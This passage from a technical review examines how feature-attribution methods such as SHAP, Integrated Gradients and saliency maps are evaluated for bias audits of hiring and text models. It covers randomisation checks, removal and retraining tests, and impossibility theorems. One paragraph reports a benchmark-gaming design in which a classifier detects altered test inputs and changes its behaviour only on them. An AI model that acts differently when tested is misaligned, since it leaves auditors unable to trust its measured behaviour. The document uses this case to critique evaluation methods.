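Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that explanations should respond to the weights, but they object to ranking methods by how much the maps change. They noticed that Guided Backpropagation and several forms of LRP did worse than gradient methods on the cascading test but better on a removal test that blurs the top-scored regions, and they investigated why.

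The maps from before and after randomisation are alike partly because randomising from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ the randomised upper part. If $\phi$ does not respond to some feature, neither does $g(\phi(x))$, for any $g$. A faithful method must then score that feature near zero in both maps. In a hiring model whose early layers do not respond to punctuation, commas should score zero however random the later layers are.

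Large activations also tend to keep their influence as they pass through random neurons. Suppose a random neuron receives two equally numerous groups of activations, with those in one group at least ten times as large as those in the other. A theorem in the paper shows that the chance of the weaker group outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. The regions that produced large activations in the lower layers therefore continue to dominate the output, so a faithful map should still highlight them.

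Skip connections add to the effect because they bypass the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of the image classifier ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals. Because the model had hardly changed, a nearly unchanged explanation was correct.

The other part of the reason is that noise does well on the test. SSIM contains the factor

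$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the scores in matching patches of the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A "method" that ignored the model and printed new random numbers each time would therefore score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are known to resemble noise, which helps them here. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation has any effect on the explanation, but that it cannot say which of two passing methods is better.

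I find nothing in the replies that rescues a map which does not move at all when every weight is random.

 *Playing the Network Backward* supplies the relevant case, because it randomised whole networks and left no trained lower part.

In that experiment, *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) still found a rank correlation of 0.454 between the maps that one form of LRP gave for a trained vision transformer and a fully random one. The correlation was 0.341 for ε-LRP on VGG-16, an older image network. The paper also found that the routes by which relevance travels back through the network had changed almost completely. But an auditor sees only one score per pixel, and the change was lost when the method added up the routes to produce those scores.

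### The task, the architecture and the measure

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images confounded the original results. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may too. They built tasks in which correct maps for the two networks should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one, so it passed the test, as the plain gradient did. They take this as a reason to doubt both the test and the earlier verdict, since a test that both methods pass gives no reason to prefer either.

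The scores also depend on the model's architecture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four methods on three systems that locate objects in photographs, and scored by eye how the maps responded to random weights. All four methods got 7 points on one system and 5 on another. On the third, Guided Backpropagation got 1 and Integrated Gradients got 5. The sample was only 15 images and the scoring was subjective, but architecture explains one of the differences. The system with the best scores has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to modify and reduces to the plain gradient.

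In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages the attributions over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, to remove the advantage of noise. The other checks whether the entropy (disorder) of the scores rises once the whole network is random, instead of comparing maps. This second version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. No method was best in all four combinations of network and data, and in some of them purely random scores ranked above SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. The scores from all ten real methods changed at least somewhat, so all ten passed if any change counts as a pass.

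The result of a randomisation test also depends on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical images, tested RISE, a method that queries the model with randomly masked images. RISE's maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.999, which would suggest that they don't depend on what the model has learned, but the highest-scored tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.096, about what chance would give. Integrated Gradients had a much lower cosine similarity, 0.628, and a higher overlap, 0.225. The cosine similarity was high for RISE because its maps are smooth. If an auditor intends to report the top-scored features, overlap among those features is the more relevant measure.

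### Text

Hiring and toxicity models mostly process text, and the results for images do not carry over directly. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, applied the cascading test to a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Randomizing the classification layer alone made the Integrated Gradients scores dissimilar to the originals, with a median cosine similarity near zero. They attribute the difference from images to the step that combines the scores for an embedding's dimensions into one score per word. Word embeddings have no outlines that could remain visible in the scores, and summing the signed scores largely cancels the influence of the input.

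Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) got less reassuring results in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They tested four language models on four datasets, one of which involves predicting a person's profession from a biography, and compared the top-scoring quarter of words in each text. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model from a different random start, which gave nearly the same predictions. The figures below are the average overlap, as a percentage of all the words that either model put in its top quarter. Two random selections would overlap by about 14%.

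| Method | Two equivalent trained models | Trained model and randomised model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Randomising the classifier changed the gradient scores no more than retraining it did. Only with KernelSHAP was the difference between the two cases clear. However, Zafar and colleagues randomised just the layers on top of the language model, so Binder's point about trained lower layers applies strongly here. But Kokhlikyan and colleagues saw a sharp change after randomising only the top layer, so the two studies must differ in some other way too. The most likely difference is in how they treated the sign of the scores. Zafar and colleagues reduced each word's gradient scores to an L2 norm, which discards the sign, while Kokhlikyan and colleagues summed the signed scores. This is a problem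 for auditors because the L2 norm was the version that tracked individual unfairness better in tests by Wang and colleagues.

The unit of text can matter as well. In *More Than Words* (2021), SHAP scores for whole sentences distinguished trained from untrained models better than scores for single tokens in 10 of 12 cases.

More studies should compare the scores of equally good models, because a similarity of 0.6 means little unless we know how similar such models' scores would be. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) offers a fuller design for this comparison. The study fine-tuned 200 copies of a text classifier that differed only in the random seed, kept those of equivalent accuracy, and compared their LRP scores on texts where all of them agreed.

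*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares trained and random versions of the Pythia models, which generate text. It tests sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into parts that people can try to label. In many settings, the autoencoders' usual quality scores were similar for both versions. This is not direct evidence about attributions, but it is a good reason to run a random-weights comparison on a chatbot before relying on explanations of its decisions, rather than assuming that a pass on BERT carries over.

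### What a pass is worth

Sarpong and Commey call the two tests necessary but not sufficient. In the linear hiring model, for example, a faulty method could swap two columns, reporting the weight of experience as the score for "women's" and vice versa. It would give "women's" a score of +0.02 for the trained model, although the true weight is −0.08, and a score of −0.03 with random weights. The method would pass both tests because its scores change whenever the weights change, and would also change if someone shuffled the labels, but an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model favours women.

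Both tests destroy everything the model has learned at once, so a method's scores can change in response without correctly reflecting any one thing the model had learned. An audit for sex discrimination concerns one learned association among thousands. Testing whether an attribution reflects that association requires changing it while leaving the rest of what the model learned alone. Adebayo and other colleagues later came closer to this by deliberately planting biases in models.

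## Do removal and retraining tests show that the top-scored features matter?

Randomisation tests change the model and check whether the attributions change too, whereas removal tests change the input and measure how the model's output changes. If the top-scored words of a CV contributed most to a rejection, deleting them should affect the hiring score more than deleting other words would. Because the test compares the attribution ranking with the model's behaviour, it could catch a faulty method that reports each column's weight under another column's name.

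### Deleting words from the input

The two standard measures for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label, $r$ the set of top-scored words, and $x \setminus r$ the text without them:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

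A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose a model rejects a CV with probability 0.90, and an attribution ranks "women's" and "gap" first. The probability drops to 0.60 without those two words and to 0.85 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.30, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05, so the attribution scores well on both.

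Removal tests require choosing how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and compare them with those for random scores. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.058 for random scores, 0.129 for attention weights, 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME. LIME came first on six of the seven datasets, but it has an advantage because it fits its scores to the model's outputs for texts with words removed, which is nearly the same task as the test.

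Some evaluations also treat completeness as a test of faithfulness but, as Sarpong and Commey note, any method that satisfies it passes trivially.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

Deleting words or pixels produces inputs unlike those in the model's training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing. This is the out-of-distribution objection. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour, the accuracy of a standard image classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the pictures, and the first classifier failed mainly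 because it had not been trained on pictures like them.

Filling the gaps with other words makes the input look more natural, but the new words may carry some of the information that the tester meant to remove. *ICE* (2026) compared deletion with replacement by words from similar text and found that the choice of method affects an attribution's measured faithfulness.

Chatbots add two complications, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper. A chatbot can answer from what it learned in training, so its answer may not change when the supposedly important words are deleted. It may also refuse to respond to mangled text. If a chatbot that screens CVs refused to rate one because too many words were missing, a deletion test could record a large effect that didn't depend on which words were deleted.

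A vendor could also exploit the difference between natural and damaged inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) combined a classifier with a detector that recognises whether an input is a full text, a text with words missing or only a few extracted words. The system could then change its behaviour only on the damaged inputs. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the comprehensiveness of attention weights rose from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random scores rose from 0.05 to 0.65. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2.

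### Remove and retrain

The response of Hooker and colleagues to the out-of-distribution objection was RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which gives the model a chance to get used to the damage:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the top-scored share of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
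4. Do this for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels, with five trainings each, and compare the results with those for pixels removed at random.

The lower the retrained accuracy, the better the attribution has done at finding informative pixels.

The first test of the procedure used artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried any information about the label. It removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the useless features had mattered. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

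The main experiments used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes). This table gives the accuracy, in per cent, on two of these datasets after removing 90% of the pixels and retraining.

| How the pixels were ranked | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| (No pixels removed) | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| At random | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 |
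| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal and worse than an edge detector that ignores the model. SmoothGrad did worse still, since removing the 90% of pixels it scored highest barely lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy. The exceptions were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients of noisy copies of the input before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of those gradients. Both beat random removal by a wide margin on all three datasets.

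The basic methods did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, which left pixels with large negative scores in the picture, where a new model could use them. When they squared the scores first, so that only size counted, the same three methods did slightly better than random. Squaring alone did not explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did much better, and they left that question open. They noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

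### When a proxy takes over

If accuracy does not fall, either the removed features were useless or other features carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and treat it as manageable for images. In a bias audit it is a much bigger problem, because protected characteristics usually have proxies.

Suppose a company had equal numbers of male and female applicants, and interviewed 80% of the men and 20% of the women. It trains a model to predict those decisions from three columns: sex, sports club and commuting distance. The type of club matches the applicant's sex in 95% of cases and is otherwise uninformative, and commuting distance is irrelevant. The best accuracy a retrained model could reach is as follows.

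| Columns removed | What the retrained model uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sex | 80% |
| Commuting distance | Sex | 80% |
| Sports club | Sex | 80% |
| Sex | Sports club | 77% |
| Sex and sports club | Nothing useful | 50% |

The 77% comes from 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20. The original model relies on sex alone, so a faithful attribution ranks sex first. Removing that column and retraining lowers accuracy by only three percentage points, and accuracy would not fall at all with a perfect proxy. An auditor who judged by retrained accuracy would conclude that sex hardly mattered, although changing the sex column would reverse every decision the original model made.

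Retraining shows what a new model could learn from the remaining data, but a discrimination claim concerns the model that made the decision. Hooker and colleagues concede that the model they evaluate is not the one that produced the attributions. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed features were very probably informative to the original model too. That is reasonable for comparing attribution methods across a large benchmark, but an auditor can conclude little from it about one deployed system.

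Retraining tests are also hard to run in practice. An outside auditor rarely has the vendor's training data, and retraining takes a lot of compute. The original study trained five models on each of 540 altered datasets, for a total of 2,700 trainings.

### Recursive ROAR for text

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and dealt with the redundancy. In their example review, "The movie is great. I really liked it.", ordinary ROAR might mask "great" and then "movie", but "liked" would still show that the review is positive. Recursive ROAR recomputes the attributions on the retrained model before each further round of masking. With "great" masked, the retrained model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful attribution will rank that word first and the next round will mask it.

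In the hiring example, the first round would remove sex and leave accuracy at 77%. The retrained model would rely on the sports club, so the second round would remove that column too, and accuracy would fall to 50%. The auditor would have found the proxy, but the deployed model never used it.

To summarise the results in one number, Madsen and colleagues compare two curves. Let $p(r)$ be the retrained accuracy after masking a share $r$ of the words in order of their scores, and $b(r)$ the accuracy after masking the same share at random:

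$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\, dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\, dr}$$

A method that does no better than chance scores zero, and one that removed all the useful information at once would score 100%. The tests covered four methods on eight datasets with two architectures, an LSTM (an older type of network that reads a text word by word) and the transformer RoBERTa. These are some of the scores, in per cent.

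| Task | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa: gradient | RoBERTa: Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Artificial reading puzzles (bAbI-3) | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

On the sentence-pair task, Integrated Gradients was the best method tested on RoBERTa but worse than chance on the LSTM. No method was best in every case, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness has to be measured separately for each task and model. A vendor therefore can't cite a good benchmark result for one classifier as evidence about another. Madsen and colleagues also say that even a new measurement applies to an architecture and not to a particular trained model, because every step trains a new one.

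Accuracy usually fell most during the masking of the first 10% or 20% of features. The rankings below that point were mostly noise, so an auditor should be careful about reading anything into the exact position of an identity word halfway down the list.

### Answers hidden in the gaps

Masking can also leak the correct label. An attribution computed for that label marks "bad" as important in negative reviews, so the test masks the word there but may leave it in positive reviews, as in "not bad at all". A model retrained on the masked reviews can then use "bad" as a sign of a positive review, and its accuracy can rise as the test removes more words. Madsen and colleagues argue that this leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

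In images, the shape of the removed area can leak the label. If the removed pixels outline a bird, a retrained classifier can recognise the bird from the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this leakage strongly affects the results of pixel-removal tests and helps explain why different tests rank the methods differently. Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills each missing pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours. This makes the hole hard to detect, which stops a model from predicting the label from the hole's shape (*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, 2024). ROAD also needs no retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99% and would let an auditor test the deployed model itself.

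### Better scores from blurring

ROAR and ROAD share a weakness unrelated to leakage. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) shows that an attribution can score better on these tests by losing information about the model.

The proof uses two bits, like two yes-or-no answers in each applicant's file. Both answers are as random as coin flips, and the correct label equals the first answer. The attribution gives the answers scores of 2 and 1 in half of the cases and 1 and 2 in the other half, depending on which answer the model relies on. The test removes the answer with the higher score, so the first answer remains in half of the files and a retrained model can get 75% of the labels right.

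The two scores always add up to 3. A new attribution could assign this sum to the first answer and slightly less to the second. This attribution is the same in every case, so it contains no information about the model. But the test now always removes the first answer, and retrained accuracy drops to 50%, so the new attribution does better under ROAR.

As the example shows, the features that predict the label can differ from the features the model uses, and ROAR rewards an attribution for finding the ones that predict the label. Suppose a model penalises women, but the labels record actual job performance, which is unrelated to sex. A faithful attribution ranks sex highly, but removing sex does not lower a retrained model's accuracy, so the attribution scores poorly even though it reveals the bias an auditor is looking for.

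Song and colleagues then looked for the same effect in real image classifiers. They altered the attribution maps with operations that look at neither the image nor the model, such as a Gaussian blur, which mixes each pixel's score with those of its neighbours. A result from information theory, the data processing inequality, guarantees that this cannot add information about the model:

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

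Here $X$ is the image, $A$ the original map, $\tilde{A}$ the altered one, and $Z$ the model and the attribution method. The function $I$ measures how much information one quantity contains about another.

The 81 comparisons covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates. Blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of them and the average ROAD score in 78. Replacing each score with the highest one nearby improved the ROAR average in 74 and the ROAD average in 76. Many of the differences were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, were inconclusive.

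This is because both tests favour maps whose top-scored pixels form solid patches. On a set of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after removing half of the pixels at random, but 28% after removing a single random rectangle of the same area, though neither choice depends on the model. Across the real attribution methods, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy on each dataset and at each removal rate. This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since removing whole objects would improve a method's result even if its maps reflected nothing about the classifier.

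Song and colleagues caution that the bias may take another form in text and tables, which have no pixels to blur. But the two-bit example doesn't depend on images, so it applies unchanged to a table of applicants.

### Tests for chatbots

Retraining a large language model for every step of a test is impractical, so current benchmarks return to altering the input of a fixed model. Liu and colleagues removed words in two tasks, translation and predicting the last word of a passage. Their attribution scores for the whole output distribution and for the model's confidence beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Neither task produces value-laden outputs, and a method that does well on such a benchmark may not track bias well.

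Other tests remove words at random, keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, and then measure how much the model's probabilities for the next word change. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this design is flawed because a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients only 18. Random scores therefore got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.089 (higher is better in this version of the measure).

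Their correction raises all $m$ scores of a text to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the words:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Huang and Chan applied the corrected test to two small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and averaged the results over five datasets and the whole range of $\pi$. Every method beat random scores on sufficiency, but some did worse than random on comprehensiveness. For Llama, comprehensiveness was 0.779 for random scores, 0.768 for attention weights, and 0.919 for the best method, which is new and introduced in the same paper. For Mistral, it ranged only from 0.490, for the plain gradient, to 0.520, with random scores at 0.499.

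Most methods did better than random scores only when $\pi$ was above 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. An auditor who reports the three highest-scored words in a CV relies on the top of the ranking, where this test offers the least support for the scores.

### Agreement and validity

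The troubles with removal tests fall into two groups, and the definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, from the company Guide Labs, has a condition for each. The first is agreement, which requires the attribution to predict the effect of each intervention in advance. If $\hat{\Delta}$ is the predicted change in the output and $\Delta$ the change that actually occurs, then

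$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is the largest error that the user will tolerate. The second condition is validity: the model's training must have prepared it for the altered inputs that the intervention creates.

By this standard, gradients generally fail on agreement, because they describe tiny changes and people want to know about large ones. Occlusion and SHAP generally fail on validity, because they test the model on inputs with pieces missing. Guide Labs' remedy is to train the model on masked text from the start, so that inputs with missing words resemble its training data. Its model Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs has an interest in the conclusion, and its remedy doesn't help an auditor who must examine a model someone else has already built.

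For that auditor, a counterfactual swap avoids much of the validity problem. A CV that mentions a men's chess club is an ordinary CV, so the model isn't responding to damaged text. The auditor can also check an attribution against the $\Delta$ from the swap.

### The size of an effect and its direction

Agreement covers both the size and direction of an output's change, and a method can succeed at one and fail at the other. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) measured the two separately. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract thousands of internal features from GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. They trained simple classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews using these features, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution. Then they increased one feature at a time inside the language model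 and recorded whether "wonderful" became more likely relative to "awful" as the next word.

Across 116 features, SHAP scores correlated with the size of the measured effects at 0.256 for a linear classifier and 0.279 for a small neural network. When direction was also counted, the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Integrated Gradients did about as well on size and no better on direction. With the neural network, the attribution methods agreed with one another far more closely (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so an auditor can't confirm one method's ranking by getting similar rankings from the others.

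This is a hard test for SHAP because SHAP explained the added classifier, while the interventions measured the language model itself. Some of the mismatch may come from differences between the two. The linear classifier's own weights did predict direction, with a correlation of 0.410, which suggests that the classifier contained the information and that SHAP scores averaged over many reviews lost it. Scores for individual reviews predicted direction better than the averages did, but their correlations with the measured effects were still only about 0.1.

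Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew which features had changed. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, SHAP distinguished the changed features from the others with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word in a sentence, the AUROC was 0.520, even though the language model's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. If the same holds for hiring models, attributions would be better for finding a phrase that counted against an applicant than for showing that she was rejected because her CV lacked something.

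## Can an attribution settle whether a decision depends on a protected characteristic?

Removal tests evaluate an attribution method over many inputs. An auditor reviewing one rejected applicant has a narrower question, such as whether the hiring score would have been different if the applicant had been a few years younger. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that answering such a question with SHAP or Integrated Gradients can be no more reliable than random guessing.

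### The audit as a hypothesis test

Suppose the applicant is 50, and the auditor asks whether the output would change if the applicant were up to three years younger or older. The auditor applies a rule to the attributions, such as "answer yes if the score for age is larger than 0.1". The rule's sensitivity is the probability of a yes when the output does depend on age in that range, and its specificity is the probability of a no when it doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues evaluate both probabilities for the models on which the rule does worst, because the auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of model is being audited.

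Someone who ignored the attributions and answered yes with probability $p$ would have a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$. The theorem is that no rule can beat this:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule is guaranteed to detect dependence on age 90% of the time, then when a model does not depend on age, the rule cannot be guaranteed to clear it more than 10% of the time.

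The result covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of other models, its attributions are the sums of those models' attributions. So if a model adds up separate functions of age, experience and education, the attribution for age comes from the age function alone.

### Two models with the same attribution

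The problem is already visible in a model with one feature. Completeness then leaves SHAP no choice, because the only score has to equal the whole difference between the output and the average output:

$$a(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Suppose half of past applicants are aged 45 to 55, spread evenly across those ages, and the rest are younger or older. The first of three hypothetical models gives a score of 0.60 to everyone aged 45 to 55 and 0.20 to everyone else. In the second, the score falls by 0.04 per year of age, from 0.60 at 45 to 0.40 at 50 and 0.20 at 55, and everyone else gets 0.40. The third gives everyone 0.40.

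| Model | Output at 47 | Output at 50 | Output at 53 | Average output | SHAP score at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat near 50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Steep near 50 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

An auditor who treated a large score as evidence would wrongly conclude that the flat model depends on age between 47 and 53 and that the steep model does not. The flat model does use age over a wider range, since a 30-year-old gets only 0.20. The steep and constant models give this applicant the same output and the same attribution, so no rule based on those two values could tell them apart.

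The proof generalises from this pair. Take two models that behave differently near the applicant. Changing their outputs for people whose ages are far from the applicant's shifts the models' averages, and so their scores, without affecting their behaviour near the applicant. The scores can therefore be made equal. If the auditor's rule returns yes with probability $p$ for that shared attribution, its sensitivity is at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because each model can be built as a sum of single-feature functions, which can be adjusted separately until all the scores match.

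This argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the class of possible models includes functions that behave one way near the applicant and another way further away, which is easily true of neural networks. The second is that the baseline includes inputs outside the range that the question is about. An auditor can avoid the second assumption by using a 47-year-old with the same CV as the baseline, but the score for age is then just the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and for that 47-year-old.

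### Small changes and wrong signs

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it gives the correct answer for very small changes. In the example, the gradient is −0.04 per year for the steep model and 0 for the constant one.

However, a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it can be misleading for a change of three years. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other data that the prediction alone left possible. The paper shows that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if the function's steepness is limited. They become informative if the gradient's rate of change is limited too.

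Suppose the auditor knows that the steep model's gradient changes by at most 0.01 per year of age between ages 47 and 50. Going from 50 to 47 should then raise the output by 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, with an error of at most 0.01 × 3² / 2 = 0.045. The auditor can conclude that the output rises by at least 0.075, and so depends on age. If the gradient could change by 0.1 per year, the error could be as large as 0.45 and the auditor could conclude nothing. To use the gradient this way, the auditor needs a tight enough bound on how much it changes, and vendors rarely supply one.

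Attributions can also mislead about the direction of a feature's effect. In a simple class of polynomials, Bilodeau and colleagues find that the sign of an attribution is wrong in between a quarter and a half of cases. The function $f(x) = x^2$ shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be how many decades older than average an applicant is, with the average applicant as the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives age a score of $x^2$, which is positive for everybody except the average applicant. For anyone younger than average, a slightly higher age would lower the output, but a reader would naturally take the positive score to mean that being older helps. The score does correctly show that the applicant did better than a person of average age.

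### Ordinary trained networks

The theorem is a worst-case result, proving that confusable models exist but not that training ever produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, which included tables and images, and tested attributions on two tasks. The recourse task was to tell from the attribution whether raising or lowering a feature would improve the result. The spurious-feature task was to tell whether the output responded to changes in a feature near its original value, which is much the same question as in a bias audit. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing, and simply evaluating the model repeatedly could outperform more complex attribution methods.

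That makes it hard to dismiss the theorem as relevant only to contrived functions. But the theorem doesn't give an error rate for any particular hiring or lending model, which would have to come from tests on that model.

### Characteristics with only two values

The theorem applies only to features that are continuous or have more than a few values, such as age, income, and the embeddings that represent a word like "women's" in a language model. It does not apply to a column that records sex as one of two values, because there are no more distant values at which the model's output could change to compensate.

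If a model's only feature is sex, SHAP can show whether a decision depends on it. Suppose the model outputs 0.42 for women and 0.53 for men, and 60% of past applicants are men. A woman's SHAP value for sex is then 0.60 × (0.42 − 0.53) = −0.066. This value is zero only if the model treats women and men alike, and dividing it by 0.60 gives the difference between the two outputs. With three equally common ethnic groups, a zero no longer shows equal treatment. If the outputs are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.25, their average is 0.40, so a member of the first group gets a SHAP value of zero even though the model would give a different output if their ethnicity were changed.

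Real models have other features too, and then even a two-valued characteristic is not safe. Suppose a hiring model uses sex and whether there is a gap in employment, and the four combinations are equally common among past applicants:

| | Gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Man | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a woman with a gap, the expected output rises from 0.55 to 0.60 if SHAP adds her sex first, and falls from 0.45 to 0.40 if it adds her sex after the gap. SHAP averages the two changes, so sex gets a score of zero and the gap gets −0.15, which is her entire shortfall from the average. Yet with a cut-off of 0.50, the company rejects her and would have interviewed a man with the same CV. The decision is biased by the definition that Sonna and Grastien start from, even though SHAP attributes her shortfall only to the gap.

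*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) catalogues errors of this kind in functions whose features and outputs are all yes or no. It calls a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to some set of features that guarantees the decision but would no longer do so if any feature were dropped. Relevant features can have a Shapley value of zero, and irrelevant ones can have a nonzero value. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that functions with these errors exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features, beyond toy cases with three or four. Like the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this proof shows that the errors can occur but doesn't estimate how often they do.

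### Does a curve of scores help?

*InstaSHAP* (2025) replies directly to the theorem, objecting that the hypotheses concern a whole neighbourhood of the input, while a SHAP value at one point was meant to describe only that point. Looking at how the SHAP value varies along the feature is enough to answer all of the questions easily, at least when the model is additive, meaning a sum of one-feature functions.

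This is correct, and it works on the steep model above, whose SHAP scores at ages 47, 50 and 53 are 0.12, 0 and −0.12. These scores reveal the slope, while the constant model's scores are all zero. But this is a weak defence of attribution in an audit, because to compute the score at 47 the auditor has to run the model on a 47-year-old, and so already has the output of 0.52 to compare with 0.40.

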